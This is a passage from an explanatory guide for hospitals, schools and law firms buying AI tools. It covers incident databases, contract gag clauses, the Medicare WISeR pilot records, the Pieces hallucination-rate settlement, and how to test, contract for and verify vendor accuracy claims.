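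*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searching these databases for known failures as highly burdensome, partly because device classifications have no codes for AI. It's easier to ask the vendor for every report, notice and recall involving its product, and then check a few of the databases for anything the vendor left out.

### Incident databases and flaw reports

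Most AI scribes, legal research tools and essay markers aren't medical devices, so none of those databases cover them. US hospitals can still report problems with these tools voluntarily. The Joint Commission's guidance encourages them to submit de-identified reports of AI failures and near misses through existing patient safety channels or CHAI's registry, according to National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025). Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to report, but buyers can't look up a product in a registry that doesn't name it.

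Public incident databases cover every sector, including law and education. The AI Incident Database groups public reports about each event and includes near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI incidents and hazards.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an event has to pass before it reaches such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database.

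Dramatic events are more likely to pass these filters. When an AI scribe omits a patient's remark about suicidal thoughts, the case usually fails the first filter because nobody notices the omission. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that reliance on media coverage also overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. A small vendor may have no entries only because journalists haven't written about it.

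*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents from three public databases, all involving children. It doesn't record which company made each system, so a school can't use its data to look up a vendor. The school could still use the kinds of incident as a list of failures to ask about. The data probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

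Details of how a failure happened are also often missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four existing collections, which record how an AI agent went wrong only partly or not explicitly. It proposes required fields for this information.

Flaw reports can warn buyers before anyone has been harmed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It compares 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Most channels asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or the product it was in, although developers said they needed both to fix a problem.

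In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and better coordination among the companies affected. FLARE-AI is a working form that sends one report to several developers and databases at once. The researchers developed it with feedback from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Reporting a general model's failures would mostly help upstream developers. If someone reports that a model tends to drop negations ("no chest pain" becomes "chest pain"), the report may reach the developer but not the vendor that built a discharge-summary tool on the model. A hospital can ask its vendor whether the upstream developer passes on such reports, and what the vendor does with them.

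### Contracts that stop customers from talking

The simplest way to learn about a tool's failures is to ask another customer, but their contract may forbid them to answer. Software companies have used such terms for decades. The best known is the DeWitt clause, which bars customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's permission. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

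Even without mentioning benchmarks, a vendor can stop customers from sharing the failures they find by defining "confidential information" to include anything the customer learns about the product's performance. A law firm that agreed to this could discover that its research tool relies on overruled cases and be barred from warning another firm.

Vendors have some legitimate concerns about customers publishing test results. A customer's test may be badly designed or use an old version, and a published prompt could help competitors. A contract can address these concerns without letting the vendor block publication. It can require the customer to name the version tested, leave out trade secrets and send the vendor the results 30 days before publication.

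Under a US federal regulation, 45 CFR 170.403, companies with certified health-record software can't stop hospitals and other customers from discussing its usability, security or their experience of using it, among other subjects. The companies also can't restrict reports of adverse events and hazards to government agencies, accreditors or patient safety organisations. They can still restrict disclosure of parts of the software that users don't see, which might include a prompt like the one the Groningen researchers had to leave out of their paper.

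Congress put the basic ban in the 21st Century Cures Act, so ONC can't abolish it by cutting its own rules, as it did with the source attributes. But ONC can change the details, so a hospital should check the current regulation before relying on an exception. The ban applies to companies that hold a certificate, and a start-up that sells only an AI scribe may not have one.

Law firms and schools have no equivalent rule. Nobody seems to have counted how many legal or education vendors use gag terms, so a buyer has to read its own contract, including any online terms the contract links to. It should search for the words "benchmark" and "disparage" and check how the contract defines confidential information. Public schools and courts may have to release some records under open-records laws whatever the contract says.

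Failures can also stay hidden even when no contract term forbids disclosing them. EDDS withheld the names of the ten education platforms it audited in England, and the ICO gave its reports only to the companies concerned.

### What Medicare knew about its contractors

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is a rare case where outsiders can see failures that a buyer knew about and didn't publish. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there have to request advance approval for certain procedures, and six private companies use AI to help review the requests. The companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay a claim. A human clinician has to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

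The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot in March. On 27 October it released more than 800 new pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters in which CMS demanded explanations or corrections from four of the six companies, all within the first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the problems CMS raised:

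| Company | State | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews.

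Some of this was already public. In June, Healthcare Dive reported that a member of Congress said CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, which Virtix disputed. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) discussed the order in early September. But an insurer considering Genzeon or Zyter over the summer would have had little chance of learning about their letters.

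Most of the failures involved late or missing paperwork, so they reveal little about whether the AI made good recommendations. The letters also don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. A figure from Texas is closer to what a buyer would need. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI there approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). This shows how much the result depends on careful human review, but it isn't an error rate, since the software may be meant to pass doubtful cases to a person.

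The most useful disclosure in the records came from a vendor. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it would start with software that lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested, according to EFF's account of an earlier batch of records. CMS had refused to delay the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A known-failure list should include what CMS learned before the launch, which was the failure, the reason for it and a workaround. The public learned the same information about nine months later.

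EFF had also asked CMS for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. After the first release of records, EFF said important questions about the AI systems remained open. CMS is still producing records.

### Lawsuits, attackers and diligent vendors

Vendors worry that a list of known failures will become evidence against them, and it could. A patient who had a stroke after surgery with TruDi alleges in a lawsuit that Acclarent, the company that sold it, "knew or should have known" that its AI was unreliable. Acclarent denies this. A dated entry on a list would help prove what a vendor knew and when.

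But the vendor's support log could prove the same thing, and courts can usually order companies to hand over such records. A vendor that warned its customers about a failure is also likely to be in a better position than one that knew and didn't tell them. A list would mainly hurt a vendor that left serious failures unfixed for years.

A list of known failures could create legal risk for the buyer too. A hospital that was warned that a tool could omit allergies and did nothing would have trouble defending itself after a patient was harmed. Some hospitals' lawyers may therefore prefer not to ask for a list, which might protect the hospital without making its patients any safer.

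The concern about attackers applies to only some entries. Nobody can attack a clinic by knowing that its scribe drops mental-health details, but if a vendor publishes the exact wording that gets past a school chatbot's filter, pupils will use it. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Until then, the vendor can withhold the wording and still tell schools how often attempts to get round the filter succeed. Coordinated disclosure works less well for AI than for ordinary software, because the same trick may work on several developers' models and a fix may only make it work less often.

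The hardest objection to answer is that lists of known failures put the vendors that test most thoroughly at a disadvantage. Suppose one vendor checks 10,000 summaries and lists 40 serious errors, a rate of 0.4%. Its competitor checks 100 summaries, finds no errors and provides an empty list. With so few checks, the competitor's true rate could be as high as 3%, more than seven times the first vendor's, so a buyer who prefers the shorter list may choose the worse tool.

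A vendor may list few known failures because its product rarely fails or because it checked few outputs. Requiring every vendor to state how many outputs it checked would help buyers tell which, but only if they look at more than the number of failures listed. Buyers could also score vendors on how thoroughly they looked for failures and give no points for a short list. If a vendor with hundreds of customers says it knows of no failures, the buyer should ask to see last month's support log.

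## How can a buyer put these demands in a contract and check the answers?

A buyer that asks for the support log before signing should also have the contract state the vendor's accuracy figures and the method used to produce them. A case from Texas shows why the method matters.

### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts notes and summaries about hospital patients. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is also 0.001%. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals used the products.

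Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which carries no fine, and complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented it. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the company also pointed out that no industry-wide system exists for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. That's a fair point, and a good reason for a vendor to publish its own definition. Paxton's office didn't respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so outsiders can't tell whether the figures were wrong, or by how much.

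The terms are useful whoever was right. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's note on the settlement, explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. If it discloses them itself, it must also explain how it calculated them. Pieces must give customers documents covering:

- known or "reasonably knowable" harmful uses and misuses of its products;
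- known or reasonably knowable risks and limitations, including injuries that inaccurate output could cause;
- the products' intended purpose and any training that users need;
- whatever else users reasonably need to monitor the output for patterns of inaccuracy.

A buyer could copy the words "reasonably knowable" into its own contract so that a vendor can't avoid disclosing failures by not looking for them.

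Pieces must also disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, had joined a $25 million funding round for Pieces about a week earlier. That isn't improper, but a hospital that asked either one for a reference would want to know about the investment.

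The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces could ask to end it after one. In September 2025, about a year into the agreement, Smarter Technologies announced that it had bought Pieces. Customers should ask the new owner whether the terms still apply. The terms never bound other vendors, but Kelley Drye suggests that businesses use them as questions when vetting AI tools.

Texas is still using its deceptive trade practices law against AI companies. In October 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The state wants OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, but a hospital choosing a product this month can't wait for the outcome.

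### What it takes to support "one in 100,000"

If reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of severe errors is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and have treated more than 30 patients. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. By this rule, 2,000 summaries without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.15%. The table also shows how long the summaries would take to read at ten minutes each, the average for human graders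 in the study of clinical summaries that timed them.

| Claim | Clean summaries needed | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

Fifty thousand hours is about 25 years of full-time work. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to sample, but it used a quicker method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random and had an "adversarial AI" flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged ones.

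This is a sensible way to save time, but the physician never sees the errors that the AI misses. If the AI screens n summaries and catches a share s of severe errors, and the physician confirms none, the upper limit on the severe error rate becomes 3/(n × s). If the AI catches half of them, screening 300,000 summaries shows only that the rate is below 2 in 100,000. The spokesperson's account, as reported, includes neither the number of summaries screened nor the share of errors the AI catches, and a hospital would need both to judge the claim.

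Finding one error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to 6.3/n. A vendor that found one severe error in 300,000 summaries could therefore support a claim that its severe error rate is below 1.6 in 100,000, but not that it is below 1 in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error, that the tool stays the same throughout the test, and that each summary is an independent draw from the cases the tool will handle. Test cases often come in clusters, such as notes by the same doctor, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur gives a standard correction. With ten cases per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, it cuts the effective sample size almost in half, so 2,000 clean summaries of notes by 200 doctors would show only that the severe error rate is below about 0.3%. If the test cases don't resemble the buyer's own, a clean result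 sets no limit on errors in the buyer's use.

### Which errors, out of how many?

The contract has to define an error and specify whether the error rate is a share of sentences, of whole documents or of something else. *CARE* (2026), a paper on software that flags doubtful passages in medical summaries, cites hallucination rates ranging from 1–2% in controlled note generation to 42% in another study. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the lower one is a share of sentences and the higher one is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement.

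The low figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Some of the researchers work for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or management. If each note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, about one in four notes would contain a hallucination, and about one in eight a serious one.

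Severity is harder to define for omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. The researchers then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases and found that 21 of the 36 left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical to safety. The test is practical, but physicians can share a habit of leaving out something important.

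The audit also found one invented entry, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it when they edited the draft, but the least experienced one left it in. A contract should therefore require separate counts of the errors in the draft before editing and the errors that remain afterward.

### A completed schedule

This one-page contract schedule is invented. The vendor has filled it in for a hospital that discharges 12,000 patients a year and is buying release 4.3 of the discharge-summary tool from the earlier known-failure example.

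| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.3, prompt set 17, with the general model fixed at its June 2026 version |
| Evaluator | Two pharmacists and a physician at a university hospital that doesn't use the tool |
| Payer | The vendor paid the university hospital $70,000; the evaluators could publish any result |
| Access | The finished tool and full patient charts, but not the prompt |
| Data | 2,000 discharges from three hospitals, March to May 2026, one per patient, chosen at random; none used in development |
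| Failures tested | Omitted allergy, wrong drug or dose, invented procedure, omitted follow-up appointment |
| Not tested | Omitted mental-health details, children, stays over 30 days, errors left after doctors edit the draft |
| Grader | Both pharmacists compared every summary with the chart, and the physician settled disagreements; no automated grader |
| Result: omitted allergy | 6 of 640 patients with a recorded allergy (0.9%; upper limit 1.8%) |
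| Result: wrong drug or dose | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%; upper limit 0.46%) |
| Result: invented procedure | 0 of 2,000 (upper limit 0.15%) |
| Result: omitted appointment | 31 of 1,150 patients with an appointment (2.7%; upper limit 3.6%) |
| Known failures | Omits some allergies that appear only in scanned letters (3 of 350 such patients); sometimes records a planned procedure as done (four customer reports, not yet fixed) |

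At these rates, the hospital can expect about 24 drafts a year to contain a wrong drug or dose, and possibly as many as 55. The test found no invented procedures, but customers reported four of them, so the hospital needs the line on known failures as well as the test results.

The line on what the vendor hasn't tested may be the most useful, because vendors rarely advertise it. The Groningen study shows what that line might contain. Of the 1,065 patients discharged that week, only 300 had a finalised physician's letter to compare with the tool's version. The tool could use laboratory results only if a clinician had mentioned them in a note. Mehri and colleagues ran the tool once per patient and didn't check whether the summaries varied between runs.

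A vendor could give much less detail on the same page, entering "clinically validated, hallucination rate below 0.1%" for results and "none" for known failures. The hospital could then ask how many summaries human reviewers compared with the full chart, how many errors of each kind they found, and how many complaints about content the vendor received from customers last quarter.

If the vendor says that two doctors read 150 summaries and found nothing wrong, that evidence supports a claim of "below 2%", which is 20 times the advertised rate. That may be acceptable for a tool whose drafts doctors check carefully, but the schedule should give the result as 0 of 150.

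### Clauses that make the schedule binding

A vendor's standard terms can override the schedule. Many software contracts disclaim any promise of accuracy and exclude promises made outside the signed documents, such as those in brochures and questionnaire answers. The buyer should attach the schedule to the contract and add a clause stating that it prevails over the vendor's standard terms. A lawyer has to adapt the wording to local law, but the clauses could cover the following.

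| Clause | What the vendor promises | Detail to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warranty | The schedule is true and complete, and error rates will stay below stated limits | The sample size and number of errors that count as a breach |
| New failures | To report a failure that could cause serious harm within three working days, and others monthly | The clock starts at the first credible report, even if the vendor can't reproduce the failure |
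| Retesting | To repeat the tests before changing the model, prompt or retrieval step, and update the schedule | Urgent security fixes can go first, with test results within ten days |
| Audit and local tests | To show its test records and let the buyer run its own tests and share the results | This overrides any ban on benchmarks or broad confidentiality term |
| Flow-down | To obtain notice of model changes and relevant faults from the upstream developer, and pass it on | The vendor lists anything the developer refused to provide |
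| Remedies | To fix the failure, pay for rechecking affected records, and allow a refund and exit | Whether the general cap on liability applies |

The accuracy warranty contains two promises, one that the schedule is true and one about the future error rate. A vendor should find the first easy to make, since it knows what its own tests found, and refusing means it won't confirm that its own figures are accurate. The second carries more risk because the buyer's patients may differ from the test patients, so a vendor may have a good reason to refuse it.

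If the contract sets a maximum error rate, it also needs a rule for deciding when the tool has exceeded it. Suppose the limit is 1% and a hospital checks 200 summaries. A tool that errs exactly 1% of the time would produce three or more errors in about a third of such tests, so three errors would be weak grounds for a dispute. With 1,000 summaries, the parties could agree that 16 or more errors count as a breach. A tool at the 1% limit would fail that test by chance only about 5% of the time, while a tool with a 2% error rate would fail it about 84% of the time.

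A small vendor can't force a developer such as OpenAI to keep an old model running, so its promise never to change the model would mean little. The buyer can instead ask for as much notice as the vendor gets, new test results before the switch, and a right to end the contract if the results are worse. The vendor should remain responsible for the finished tool even when the fault started in the general model.

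Buyers often forget the cost of rechecking old summaries. If the vendor discovers in June that the tool has been omitting allergies since January, someone has to recheck about 6,000 summaries at this hospital, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. The contract should state who pays for this and require the tool to mark every summary with the tool's release number. Without that number, the hospital can't tell which summaries a warning covers.

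### Checking the vendor's documents

A buyer can check many of a vendor's statements without technical staff.

| What the vendor supplies | How to check it | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test report | Ask the evaluator for the full report, match the version and recalculate the percentages | Errors the graders missed |
| The vendor's own results | Pick 50 case numbers at random and have a professional regrade those outputs against the source records | Whether the cases resemble the buyer's |
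| Certificate or FDA clearance | Look it up in the issuer's register and read its scope and date | Anything outside that scope |
| Upstream system card | Download it from the developer and match the model's name and version | How the finished tool performs |
| Customer reference | Choose from a full customer list, and ask about discounts or investments | Failures that customer hasn't noticed |
| Known-failure list | Recreate one entry and compare the list with the support log | Failures nobody has reported |

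The buyer should pick the 50 case numbers itself, so the vendor can't choose its best ones. If the vendor's graders missed an error in 10% of outputs, the sample would almost certainly include at least one such case. If they missed an error in 2%, the chance would be about 64%. Privacy law may require the vendor to remove patients' names before sharing the charts, or to let the reviewer read them where they are stored.

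Buyers learn most by testing the tool on their own records. But finding no errors in 200 random summaries supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.5%, so buyers should also test known weak points directly. The hospital in the example could find 100 patients whose allergies appear only in scanned letters. At the vendor's reported rate, the tool would omit the allergy for about one of them. If it omitted the allergy for five or more, the vendor's figure probably wouldn't hold at that hospital, perhaps because its scans are harder to read.

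### Small buyers and reluctant vendors

Two people would need about 67 hours to check 200 summaries, and few buyers can do that for every product. They should put the most effort into tools whose unnoticed errors could do the most harm. For a lesson planner, a one-page schedule with the vendor's own results is probably enough. A discharge-summary or legal research tool also needs a local test and regular updates on known failures, even though a professional checks its output. A sepsis alert or software that looks for signs of distress in pupils should also have an outside evaluation and a silent trial.

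An undated paper from the California State Assembly warns that health providers with fewer resources may need support to keep up with new technology. Small hospitals can pool their checks of summaries, as they can with sepsis models. If ten hospitals each check 200 summaries, count errors in the same way and find none, their 2,000 checks are enough to support an error rate "below 0.15%". Each hospital should still look at its own results, because a good average can hide a site where the tool works badly.

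Many US hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, which could negotiate one schedule for all their members. School networks and bar associations could do the same. But joint purchasing can spread a weak evaluation, as it did when Ontario bought AI scribes. Members should ask for the group's test results as well as its list of approved products.

A clinic negotiating alone can ask for a one-sentence contract clause requiring the vendor to give it every test result and failure notice that the vendor gives any other customer using the same release. This adds little work for the vendor, because the documents already exist, and lets the clinic benefit from the bargaining power of larger customers. The vendor can remove any confidential information belonging to other customers.

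When a vendor refuses to disclose something, the buyer should ask why. If the vendor is worried about competitors, the buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement or read the documents at the vendor's office. If the vendor has never tested the tool, the buyer could propose a short paid trial, with the right to leave if the results are poor.

A buyer may still want a product whose vendor refuses all of this, perhaps because no competitor does the job. The buyer can then limit the tool to low-risk work, sign for one year instead of five, and budget for closer checking by its own staff. It should also ask the vendor to delete from the proposal any accuracy figure the vendor won't put in the contract, and ignore that figure when comparing products.
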